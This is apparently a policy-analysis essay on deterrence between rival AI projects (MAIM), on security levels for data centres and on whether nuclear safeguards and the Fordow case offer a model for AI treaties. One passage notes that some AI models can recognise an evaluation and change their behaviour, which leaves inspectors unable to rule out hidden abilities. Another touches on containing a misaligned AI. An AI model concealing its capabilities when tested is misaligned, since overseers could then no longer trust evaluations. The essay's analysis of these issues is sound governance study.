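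Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The example is reasonable, but a country that would notice a blackout may not know that a rival's laboratory has automated its research.

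AI Frontiers warns that this lack of visibility could lead a state to miss the breakthrough that lets a rival dominate it, or to sabotage a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame it on the race. They argue that states would be guessing about one another's progress even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that MAIM at least pushes them towards inspections. MIRI finds this circular because a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that looks much more like blackmail.

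Poor security currently provides some of the missing visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which lets well-resourced states find out what is going on. This is an awkward basis for a deterrence regime, because the same lax security may help the terrorists whom Hendrycks and Khoja want to keep out.

Sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. MIRI argues that it would usually only slow a project down, since developers can notice the damage and restore an earlier saved copy. In the small sample of games that informed its essay, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether states could keep up repeated sabotage, and whether slow-moving governments would develop the means in time.

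Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a different problem with the threat. A government loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even then. The racing state would have to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. This seems right, but it is a more modest claim than that no state would dare to race.

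The most serious objection is that a campaign of sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues expect a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can start with mild measures on the escalation ladder, which gives its rival time to negotiate. They also argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotaging it is self-defence.

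Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also disperse, conceal, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure, so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to reduce the risk of war by making the AI industry more resilient.

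The two camps disagree largely because they expect AI to develop differently. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. If so, a hardened data centre is just robust infrastructure. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a small lead into a decisive one within a year, the same building could protect a bid for dominance until it is too late to stop. MAIM also requires that AI advance neither too fast nor too slowly. Delaney observes that a rival may not notice a very fast takeoff in time, and that a very slow one may never give the leader enough of an advantage to be worth attacking.

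### A ceiling as well as a floor

This view implies that a protection treaty should set a maximum level of defence as well as a minimum. Hendrycks and colleagues propose security against rogue actors and, separately, understandings not to fortify AI projects. Nobody appears to have combined the two in one treaty.

The floor would be close to SL3, and the ceiling on security against theft would be somewhere below SL5. Delaney advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race not to pursue SL5. He argues that lower security would let states see more of each other's projects and disable them by cyberattack, with less need for missiles. The ceiling on hardening would rule out deep burial, and probably missile defences dedicated to an AI site.

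Such a treaty would conflict with much current work on AI security. The phased standard that IAPS wants and the SL5 Task Force's draft are both meant to stop state attackers. Under a ceiling on security, both projects would be helping their country break the treaty.

A ceiling could also make it harder to contain a misaligned AI, because many defences against spies also help with containment. Hendrycks and colleagues fear losing control of AI at least as much as they fear a rival's dominance, so they would probably want an exception for containment. A state that wanted SL5 for other reasons could then claim the exception.

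Limits on concrete and air defence would not stop a state from using threats to protect its data centres. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of the paper points out that a state could threaten all-out retaliation for any sabotage, and calls this "effective hardening". If rivals believed the threat, a data centre in an ordinary warehouse would be as safe from sabotage as one inside a mountain.

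Persuading the leading country to accept a ceiling would be difficult, because doing so would leave its lead exposed. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might portray such a deal as giving in to blackmail, and that the United States may not want to give up the chance to dominate.

The later history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is also discouraging. The United States withdrew in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the country from protecting itself against missiles launched by terrorists or rogue states. Russia called the decision a mistake, and later complained that the new American defences could weaken its own deterrent. An AI treaty that required members to secure their AI projects against small hostile states, but not large ones, would come under the same strain whenever the small states' hackers improved.

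## The case that the nuclear precedent does not carry over

A shared duty to guard AI sites and a limit on their defences both depend on governments being able to judge a rival's site partly by how its owner protects it. A sceptic can reply that governments do not judge nuclear plants that way. They accept the guards at a foreign reactor because inspectors have separately checked what the reactor is for, and AI has no such inspectors.

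Most published criticism addresses a different proposal, an "IAEA for AI" that would inspect AI development as the IAEA inspects nuclear programmes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Recurring objections in these works are that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, that private companies do much of the work, and that governments lack the agreement about the danger that they had after Hiroshima.

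Some of these objections have little bearing on a duty to guard AI facilities. The Amended Convention already gives licence holders the prime responsibility for protection, so it can accommodate private ownership. Governments that disagree about superintelligence can still agree that criminals should not have dangerous models. The objection about monitoring is much more serious, because monitoring may be what made nuclear guards acceptable.

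### How inspectors check what a reactor is for

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. The IAEA checks this promise through safeguards. Each of these states declares its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of any new plant as soon as it decides to build one. According to the IAEA, inspectors may visit during construction to compare the building with the design, and return later to confirm that nobody has altered it to allow secret work.

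Once a plant is running, inspectors rely mainly on accounting. The operator lists all the nuclear material in each part of the site. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the list gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material, and any changes since the last report. Inspectors count the fuel rods or containers of powder, take their own measurements and compare the results with the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. The underlying sum is simple:

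unaccounted-for material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should then hold 90 kg. If inspectors find 89.8 kg, the missing 0.2 kg may be only measurement error. But if 8,000 kg passes through a large plant in a year and the measurements are good to within 1 percent, 80 kg could disappear without leaving a clear sign in the accounts, ten times the 8 kg that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can reveal whether anyone moved material between visits.

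The type of material determines how quickly inspectors need to notice a loss. IAEA training slides give a goal of one month for material that could go almost straight into a weapon, such as separated plutonium. The goal is three months if that material is still inside used fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor. These periods roughly reflect how long a state would need to make a bomb from each.

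Accounting cannot find material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while its safeguards agreement was in force. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to those agreements. States that sign it must give information about their whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and about their nuclear research and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can usually visit a location at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. They can also collect dust and other samples, which laboratories can test for traces of undeclared work.

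Even this system provides full assurance about fewer than half of the states it covers. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 137 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. It could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For nearly all the others, it could say only that it had found no sign that anyone had diverted the material it checked.

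### Why the Convention never had to judge intent

Physical protection stops an outsider from taking the owner's material, while safeguards detect whether the owner has diverted it to weapons. Good protection is weak evidence of the owner's intentions, because a state secretly building a bomb would guard its plutonium at least as well as one that only wanted electricity.

The Amended Convention applies to nuclear material in peaceful use but has no procedure for checking that the use is peaceful. Its negotiators could leave this out because safeguards inspectors were already checking in most member states. A sceptic would argue that an AI treaty modelled on the Convention would copy the nuclear system's rules for protecting material but omit the inspections that reassure rival states.

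Recent events in Iran support this view. A 2026 statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, described Iran's programme as an urgent crisis. In June 2025 Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, and the IAEA has since been unable to verify the current situation. The EEAS complained that inspectors had lost track of the material and of Iran's capacity to enrich more, a problem that better locks on the stores would not have solved. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards untenable. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check the programme's purpose for some time.

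One reply is that safeguards also began small. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and carried out its first inspection in 1962. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) place the creation of the safeguards system in the mid-1960s and its adaptation to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s. The first comprehensive agreements under that treaty came in 1972, when the agency also published its first advice on physical protection. Its board approved the model for the Additional Protocol in 1997 (IAEA, 2022). States therefore began cooperating on physical protection before the inspection system was complete. An AI treaty could likewise start with physical protection and add checks on what facilities are used for as methods improved.

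The history makes this reply reasonable, but the process was slow. The Additional Protocol came 35 years after the first inspection, and Iraq's secret programme exposed the gap in the meantime. If one country could gain a decisive lead in AI within a few years, its rivals would be unwise to accept a similar delay.

Nuclear safeguards are also weaker than the sceptic's comparison may suggest. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it. Sanctions are up to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, publicly exposed Iran's secret work. A state can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. Governments have tolerated nuclear plants in other countries despite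 these weaknesses, so an inspection system for AI might not need to be perfect either.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel offer a test of whether guards need full safeguards to be acceptable. They never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials. The IAEA's 2024 conclusion for these countries covers only those items, not the rest of their nuclear programmes, according to a table from Japan's nuclear research agency, JAEA.

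Foreign governments appear to welcome guards in these three countries, whereas they should object if they accepted guards only where inspectors had confirmed a peaceful purpose. All three countries have ratified the Amendment, and other members did not treat ratification as cover for the three countries' weapons programmes.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* reports that NTI called Pakistan the "most improved" of the nuclear-armed states after it updated its security rules. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, even though they did not serve a peaceful purpose. The United States was more afraid that terrorists would get a Pakistani bomb than of what Pakistan might do once its weapons were more secure.

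None of this made the weapons programmes acceptable. NTI's 2023 index listed India, Israel and Pakistan among eight states that had increased their stocks of weapons-usable material over the previous three years. A government can object to another state's growing stock and still want that state to guard it well.

Unsafeguarded material is common in other countries too. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the plutonium that states declared as civilian at about 379 tonnes, of which only about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards. Most of the rest belongs to countries that already have nuclear weapons, and other governments do not seem to mind that it has guards.

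The strict claim that guarding reassures only where safeguards apply is therefore wrong, though a narrower version may still be right. India and Pakistan tested weapons openly in 1998, and hardly anyone doubts that Israel has an arsenal, although it has never confirmed this. These three countries' rivals no longer have to worry that a guarded building hides a first bomb, and they have already adjusted their forces and policies to the existing arsenals.

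Outsiders were more worried before they knew the outcome. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy pressed Israel to let American scientists inspect its new reactor at Dimona to check that it was not for weapons. He was concerned about the reactor's purpose, and stronger security would not have resolved that concern.

A state worried about a rival's AI project today is closer to Kennedy's position than to that of Israel's neighbours now. If the project might produce a decisive system, the worried state cannot assume that it will be able to adjust afterwards. The three nuclear outsiders show that states can accept guards without approving of what the guards protect, but mainly where the outcome they feared has already happened and everyone has survived it.

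### The military exemption

The Amended Convention does not apply to military material, and this exclusion covers most of the world's weapons-usable stock. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that stock at about 1,810 tonnes at the beginning of 2025. About 69 percent of it was in weapons or available for them: about 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 140 tonnes of plutonium.

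The share outside civilian programmes is larger, because some uranium is reserve fuel for naval reactors and some plutonium is former weapons material that its owners have promised not to use in new weapons. Subtracting only the 379 tonnes of declared civilian plutonium leaves about 79 percent of the world's stock. In 2016 NTI put the share of military materials at 83 percent. By either figure, the Convention's rules do not cover most of the material that could make a bomb. NTI once compared this to an aviation system that regulated only 15 percent of aircraft.

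An AI treaty with the same military exemption might miss the projects that rivals fear most. A government worried about a sudden loss of power will care more about a rival's secret project for its army or intelligence agencies than about its customer-service chatbot. The rival could exempt that project by calling it military. If the treaty copied the nuclear wording, which also excludes any facility containing military material, a single defence contract might exempt a whole commercial data centre.

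States can also move nuclear material between military and civilian use. IPFM reports that France intends to use material from weapons it dismantled in the 1990s to make new ones if necessary. In May 2025, the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. That October, Russia formally left an agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium. A company can give the army a copy of its model in an afternoon, whereas shifting tonnes of metal from one use to the other takes time and may be visible from outside.

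Defenders of the precedent can answer that civilian rules often improve military practice. In the United States, the civilian nuclear regulator licenses the two private plants that make reactor fuel for the navy and enforces security there. Companies and guards also carry their training and habits between civilian and military work. Civilian rules could influence military practice more readily in AI, because private firms build many of the systems that governments use. If the law required strong vetting and access controls at those firms, their military customers would benefit too.

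This addresses the danger of theft well, but it does less to address the fear of a breakout. A foreign government cannot tell from a civilian rule whether a military site follows it. Even among states that publish some information about their security, openness has been declining. In NTI's 2023 index, 11 of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material scored lower than in 2020 on measures that build international confidence, such as inviting foreign experts to review their security arrangements. Only Belarus and the United Kingdom improved.

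A treaty could narrow the loophole by exempting particular military models or rooms instead of the entire site. But the owner would still decide what went into the exempt rooms, and without an outside check on that decision, governments with the most to hide would benefit most from the exemption.

### One site with several uses

A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, and its owner cannot turn it into one by changing its software. To make a weapon from its used fuel, a state would have to extract the plutonium and then build a device. This requires moving radioactive material and processing it in specialised equipment, which gives inspectors several chances to notice.

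The line between civilian and military use is less clear at other nuclear plants. An enrichment plant can enrich uranium for reactor fuel and then enrich it further for a weapon. Safeguards exist largely because civilian equipment can serve a military purpose, as the Canadian-supplied reactor did in India. But converting it to military use leaves physical evidence that inspectors have learned to look for.

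An AI cluster may leave much less evidence of how it is used than a nuclear facility does. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the same chips could serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He draws on earlier work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology equipment. A silo is large, fixed and plainly military, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI clusters somewhere between the two, because they are big enough to find but their owner can change their use without any sign visible from outside.

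Inspectors with access to an AI facility may still be unable to verify what its models can do. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that nuclear inspection works because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Counting centrifuges does not get harder as their owner learns to make better bombs. Tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour. Rost therefore thinks an inspector must be at least as capable as a system to check its capabilities.

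That requirement seems too strong as a general rule. A person who could not have written a computer attack may still be able to see that it worked, so an inspector with limited skills can confirm some dangerous abilities. Rost's argument is stronger for abilities that a model does not display. A clean result from a weaker inspector might mean that the model is harmless, that the test was poor or that the model concealed what it could do. A nuclear inspector who finds an empty store does not face quite the same problem, although there could be another store that he does not know about.

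### What a count of chips would tell a rival

Supporters of international checks reply that an accounting system can track chips instead of uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares a registry of advanced chips with nuclear material accounting, since the chips are physical objects made by only a few companies. Krawec similarly proposes that data centres send a confidential list of their hardware to an international body, but she considers this unlikely to work soon because no body has the power to demand the lists.

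Ansari also gives reasons the accounts would be harder to keep. Chips do not emit radiation, so a border detector will not find a smuggled one. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can make copies that never appear in a count of hardware. Still, a rival could use a count to estimate how much computing a site can do, even if it could not learn what the owner intended. Nuclear analysts similarly estimate a country's breakout time from its centrifuges and uranium stock.

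Suppose inspectors count 100,000 chips at a site, each able to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day in total. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the site could train one in about 29 days. Nuclear inspectors aim to detect the loss of the most dangerous material within a month, and monthly visits to this site would be barely adequate.

The answer would soon change. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps halving about every eight months, as it did for language models between 2012 and 2023, the same chips could train an equally dangerous model two years later in less than four days. Inspectors would still find the same number of chips on each visit. To keep up, they would have to visit much more often or rely on continuous monitoring, which raises its own questions about spying.

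The chips can also do more than train models. Daley points out that a finished model can gain abilities without new training when its owner gives it more computing to work through a problem. A site that serves customers one day could use the same model and chips for weapons research the next, and its inventory would still be accurate.

Some still defend the comparison with nuclear inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes the IAEA as a model for multilateral oversight and points to special inspections, which the agency can seek when ordinary reports and visits don't give it enough information. Similar inspections might help if an AI site's declared work did not match its electricity use or hardware. But they would work best when the mismatch was clear, so they would be less useful against what a rival fears most, a project that looks normal until it succeeds.

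Hatz offers a broader defence, arguing that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is very different, because it supplies ideas about deterrence, shows past mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This is a fair defence of studying the precedent, but she acknowledges that copying a policy directly requires a closer match between the two technologies.

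The nuclear precedent applies reasonably well to preventing theft. Guards, vetting and access controls can protect model weights from criminals for much the same reasons they protect plutonium, and inspectors don't have to judge the owner's intentions. The precedent is much weaker for reassuring rival governments. A government that knew how many chips its rival had, and how well they were guarded, could estimate how quickly a breakout might happen, but it would need some other way to learn whether one had begun.

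## Can a rule separate protection from breakout preparation?

Governments that cannot confirm what a rival's AI project is for could still agree on which kinds of protection they will accept without alarm. They could base the agreement on the attackers a site is meant to stop, on the protective measures themselves, or on how openly the owner behaves. Nobody appears to have proposed these as alternative rules for AI sites, but each has some basis in nuclear practice or arms control. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is a good test case because Iran said the site was underground for protection and other governments did not believe it.

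### Three possible rules

One possible rule sorts security measures by the attackers they are mainly useful against. Under this rule, a state may protect a site as strongly as it likes against thieves, terrorists and disloyal staff. Measures useful mainly against foreign armed forces count as hardening, and rivals may treat them as a military matter. Nuclear regulators draw roughly this line when they leave foreign armies out of the design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site's security must be designed to stop.

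One kind of rule lists which measures are acceptable and which are suspect, whatever the owner's reasons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked this way by limiting the number of sites and interceptors. Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings against fortifying data centres, and these would probably need such a list too.

A rule based on conduct would require the owner to declare a measure early, answer questions about it and keep it in proportion to a threat the owner can name. Governments might therefore accept a measure from one state and suspect the same measure from another. The closest model is the duty under nuclear safeguards to send the IAEA the design of a new plant.

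The table applies the rules to five measures that an AI company might take.

| Measure | Rule by attacker | Rule by measure | Rule by conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted if the owner can explain its extent |
| Isolated networks | Unclear, since they stop criminals and military hackers alike | Probably accepted | Accepted if the owner names the threat |
| On-site power | Accepted as mainly commercial | Accepted | Accepted if the output fits the declared site |
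| Burial | Suspect | Suspect below an agreed depth | Depends on timing, answers and depth |
| Dispersal | Suspect without a commercial reason | Hard to put on a list | Accepted if the owner declares every site |

Vetting is the easiest measure to classify, but a government might use the term to cover removing every foreign researcher from a company and moving the rest to a closed town. Under a rule that judges conduct, a rival could object by asking what threat required these steps, but it would have no grounds to object if the rule simply listed vetting as an accepted measure.

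Hendrycks and colleagues list power plants among the targets for sabotage, so a generator inside the fence may make a project harder to stop. But developers also have commercial reasons to build their own power plants, and a rule that treated every such plant as suspect would be useless. A narrower rule, based on conduct, should require a company to explain the difference if it declares a data centre that needs 300 megawatts but builds 900 megawatts of generation.

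Dispersal usually makes theft easier, because every extra site needs its own guards. A state that spreads out its most valuable models therefore probably has a commercial reason or fears an attack. AI companies already run many data centres, often wherever they can find electricity, so it would be hard to list dispersal in a rule as a sign of breakout preparation.

Burial is the hardest protection to classify. A rule that sorts protections by the attacker they guard against would make deep burial suspect, because criminal gangs don't have air forces. But a data centre within range of Iranian drones has a good reason for a thick roof, and perhaps for a few metres of earth. A list of permitted protections could set a maximum depth, though negotiators would have to revise it as weapons improved.

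### What Iran built at Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Its letter, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), cited a "sovereign right of safeguarding" sensitive nuclear facilities through "passive defense systems". Passive defence means surviving an attack through measures such as burial, rather than shooting back. The plant would enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, a level suitable for power reactors.

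Four days later, the American, French and British leaders announced that Iran had been building the plant secretly for several years. The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* said the plant was in a tunnel complex on a Revolutionary Guard base and suggested that Iran had written because it feared exposure.

Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October, and Iran let them into every area. They found space for about 3,000 centrifuges, though Iran had not yet installed any. The building matched the design that Iran had just submitted.

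Iran gave its fullest explanation in a letter of 28 October. It said it had responded to growing threats of military attack by preparing "contingency centers" for various organisations. Because Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, was among the threatened targets, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran asked for one of these centres so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. It received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and began building a plant there, which it expected to open in 2011.

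The threat was real. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in September 2007, and the United States bombed Fordow in 2025. But parts of Iran's chronology were doubtful. Satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Iran said it had first meant the area for general-purpose shelters, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010). Other sources told the agency that design work on the enrichment plant had started in 2006. The IAEA asked to see the original design documents and to talk to the companies involved. In November 2011 it was still waiting for some of the information it needed.

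### Was Iran late?

Two versions of a safeguards rule set different deadlines for Iran to give the IAEA design information about a new nuclear plant. Under the version in its 1976 arrangements with the agency, Iran normally had to send the information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived at the plant. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, known as modified Code 3.1, which requires the information as soon as a state decides to build. In March 2007 Iran told the agency that it was suspending the stricter version.

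The IAEA replied that neither side could change the arrangement alone and that the safeguards agreement had no procedure for suspending it. On that view, Iran was about two years late even if it made the decision when it said it did. If it made the decision in 2006, it was late under its own reading of the rules too, because it accepted that the stricter rule still applied then.

President Ahmadinejad denied any violation and told reporters that the plant would not operate for 18 months (Michigan Public, 2009). Under the 180-day rule, Iran would then have been about a year ahead of the deadline. Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* describes a related Iranian argument that a plant was not nuclear until uranium gas entered the centrifuges.

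The IAEA said that Iran's late notice left it less time to plan inspections and made it less confident that Iran had no other undeclared plants. Days after the agency's board rebuked Iran in November 2009, Iran announced ten more enrichment plants. When the IAEA asked for details, Iran replied that it would provide the required information "if necessary".

### Why others suspected a weapons purpose

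President Obama's main technical objection to the Iranian plant was that its "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful programme. None of the three leaders mentioned that the plant was underground, according to the transcript in the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009).

The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* gives the calculation behind the objection. Iran had designed Natanz for 54,000 centrifuges, enough to supply fuel regularly to one large power reactor. Fordow would hold less than 6 percent as many, but if Iran configured it for weapons-grade uranium, it could make roughly enough for one bomb a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) reached a similar conclusion using a 2007 statement by the head of Iran's atomic agency that meaningful fuel production required 50,000 centrifuges.

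That comparison is a little unfair to Iran, because Natanz was far from complete. In November 2009 Iran was feeding uranium into only 3,936 centrifuges there. Fordow could have replaced about three quarters of them, which is not an unreasonable size for a back-up.

Fordow was not especially well suited to making uranium for bombs either. Iran Watch calculated in *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) that, at the rate Iran's centrifuges were actually working, 3,000 of them would have needed two years to make enough uranium for one bomb and ten years for five. American intelligence still judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and believed that the civilian atomic agency was in charge of the plant despite the military base around it.

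Later events made Iran's explanation harder to believe. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) records three declared purposes in less than two years. In October 2009 Iran said the plant would enrich uranium up to 5 percent. In September 2010 it added research and development as a purpose. In June 2011 it raised the planned enrichment to 20 percent, the level at which the IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched. Inspectors confirmed that construction followed the latest declaration, but this was less reassuring because the declaration kept changing.

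In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. Iran called the documents fake. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded from them in 2019 that Iran had originally planned Fordow to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. If so, the work there between 2002 and 2004 was probably for a weapons plant. Iran may still have wanted a protected backup when it returned to the site, since a buried plant could serve both purposes.

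### How the rules would have classified Fordow

In 2009 the right classification was probably "suspect", though there was some chance that Iran was telling the truth. All three rules lead to that classification, some for better reasons than others.

A rule that classifies measures by attacker would count Iran's site as hardening, because Iran wrote in its own letter that the site was protection against military attack. But the rule would also count the same shelter as hardening if an honest government built it for fear of bombing, because knowing which attacker Iran feared did not reveal what it planned to do with the uranium.

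A rule that lists suspect protective measures has much the same weakness. Iran put enrichment halls underground at both Natanz and Fordow, so a list that treated burial as suspect would have put both plants in the same class unless its depth limit happened to fall between them. The more useful difference in 2009 was that inspectors could watch what happened at Natanz, where they had made 31 unannounced visits between March 2007 and November 2009, whereas Iran had kept Fordow secret.

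A rule based on conduct can distinguish protection from breakout preparation. Iran did not declare the site early enough, at least on the IAEA's reading. It did better at answering questions, giving inspectors full access to the building within five weeks, but it withheld the documents that could have supported its account. A protected site was arguably proportionate to the threat from Israel and the United States.

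Critics were asking whether the plant's size suited its stated purpose, and that question therefore mattered more than proportion to the threat. A rule based on conduct would need to include it and also cover changes of purpose after construction began.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran supports this reading. Iran kept the Fordow plant inside a mountain but agreed to keep uranium out of it for 15 years, turn it into a research centre and admit inspectors regularly. The other parties could accept the plant being underground once they had limits on its use. Iran resumed enrichment there in 2019, after the United States left the deal.

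### What the Amended Convention said about it

The Amended Convention did not apply to Fordow. The Amendment was not in force in 2009, and Iran had joined neither it nor the original Convention. Iran was still a party to neither in February 2026, according to an IAEA status list.

Even if Iran had been a party to the Convention, its critics would have had very little basis in the text for objecting. The *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Centre for International Law, 2005) sets no maximum level of protection, and Principle G bases protection on the state's own evaluation of the threat. Iran could have replied that its evaluation included air attack.

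It might also have cited Principle L, on confidentiality. Confidentiality is clearly sensible for guard rotas and alarm codes, but a government that expects to be bombed might apply the principle more broadly and keep the location of an entire plant secret.

The duty that the IAEA says Iran broke came from Iran's safeguards agreement, not the Convention. An AI treaty modelled only on the Convention would therefore not require the early declaration that a rule based on conduct depends on.

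### When the thief is a state

A rule based on who the attacker is works fairly well for nuclear plants, where better guards do little to disadvantage a rival government. At a frontier AI site, a rival government may be the thief, and the highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, are meant to stop state operations. Regulators would therefore have to decide whether companies may defend against foreign intelligence services.

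If a rule counted state hackers among the threats that protection covers, a company could adopt SL5 and call all of it protection. Its rivals would then lose much of their ability to sabotage the project quietly. If the rule excluded state hackers, SL5 could look like breakout preparation, and companies would have to leave their best models within reach of foreign spies. Few governments would agree to that, particularly since many cyber units belong to the armed forces and use some of the same methods as criminals.

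But theft and sabotage often begin in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a rival could blackmail an employee into tampering with a model's weights or training data. The same employee might be able to copy the weights instead. IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with cables and with cooling or power equipment before it is installed. It also notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or years. An intruder with that much time may be able to either copy a model or corrupt it.

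Some measures do affect one more than the other:

| Measure | Effect on state theft | Effect on state sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting and two-person rules | Hinders it | Hinders it |
| Isolated networks | Hinders it | Hinders remote attacks |
| Checking equipment for tampering | Hinders it | Hinders it |
| A limit on outgoing data | Greatly slows copying of weights | Little effect |
| Shielding against stray signals from equipment | Hinders spying from nearby | Little effect |
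| Spare copies of the model at other sites | Gives thieves more targets | Makes damage easier to repair |
| Deep burial | Little effect | Hinders air attack |

A treaty could use these differences by allowing any strength of protection against copying and restricting measures that mainly defeat sabotage. A strict limit on outgoing data would suit this approach because it would hinder a thief, who needs to get terabytes out, but not a saboteur, who needs to get only a small amount of harmful code in. A rival's spies could still learn something about the project's progress, since a five-megabyte research report would take only 40 seconds to send at one megabit per second. They could also steal valuable ideas this way.

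Nobody seems to have proposed this division, and it would not go far enough. A thief could avoid the data limit by carrying storage drives out of the building. To prevent that, the company would need guards, vetting and access controls, which also hinder saboteurs. A site left open to a superpower's saboteurs would also be open to terrorists with similar skills. Measures that stop only theft are useful, but a company could not rely on them alone.

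### Whether a rule by conduct repairs the line

Suppose a country decides to build an SL5 data centre in an ordinary building above ground. It tells its rivals immediately, names foreign intelligence services as the threat, and answers reasonable questions about the site's size and purpose. Under a rule based on conduct, this is legitimate protection. That solves part of the problem, because the operator doesn't have to pretend that its security is only meant to stop criminals.

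If the country later used the site for a breakout, its rivals would still find the site as hard to steal from or quietly sabotage as if the country had built it in secret. Early notice would have given them time to respond, perhaps by negotiating limits on the site's use or improving their own projects, but it would not have restored their ability to stop the breakout.

Requiring protection to be proportionate to the threat would also limit states less than it seems to. MAIM relies on states warning one another about possible sabotage, so a government could cite its rival's warnings to justify isolated networks, spare sites and deep burial. A more credible threat of sabotage would justify more protection. A rule based on conduct would therefore need separate limits on hardening if the states bound by it wanted AI projects to remain vulnerable.

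A state can also use threats as an excuse to withhold information. In February 2026 Iran argued that ending the threats against it would create the conditions for more cooperation with inspectors. The IAEA's Director General replied that cooperation could not depend on removing "perceived threats", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). An AI agreement would need the same principle, or a threatened state could suspend its declarations when others most wanted them.

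That principle is demanding for a state that expects to be bombed, since an attacker may learn from a declaration where to aim. Deep rock still protects a site after the owner reveals its location, but a dispersed project that relies on concealment loses much of its protection once the owner declares every site. A rule based on conduct is therefore easier to reconcile with burial than with secret dispersal.

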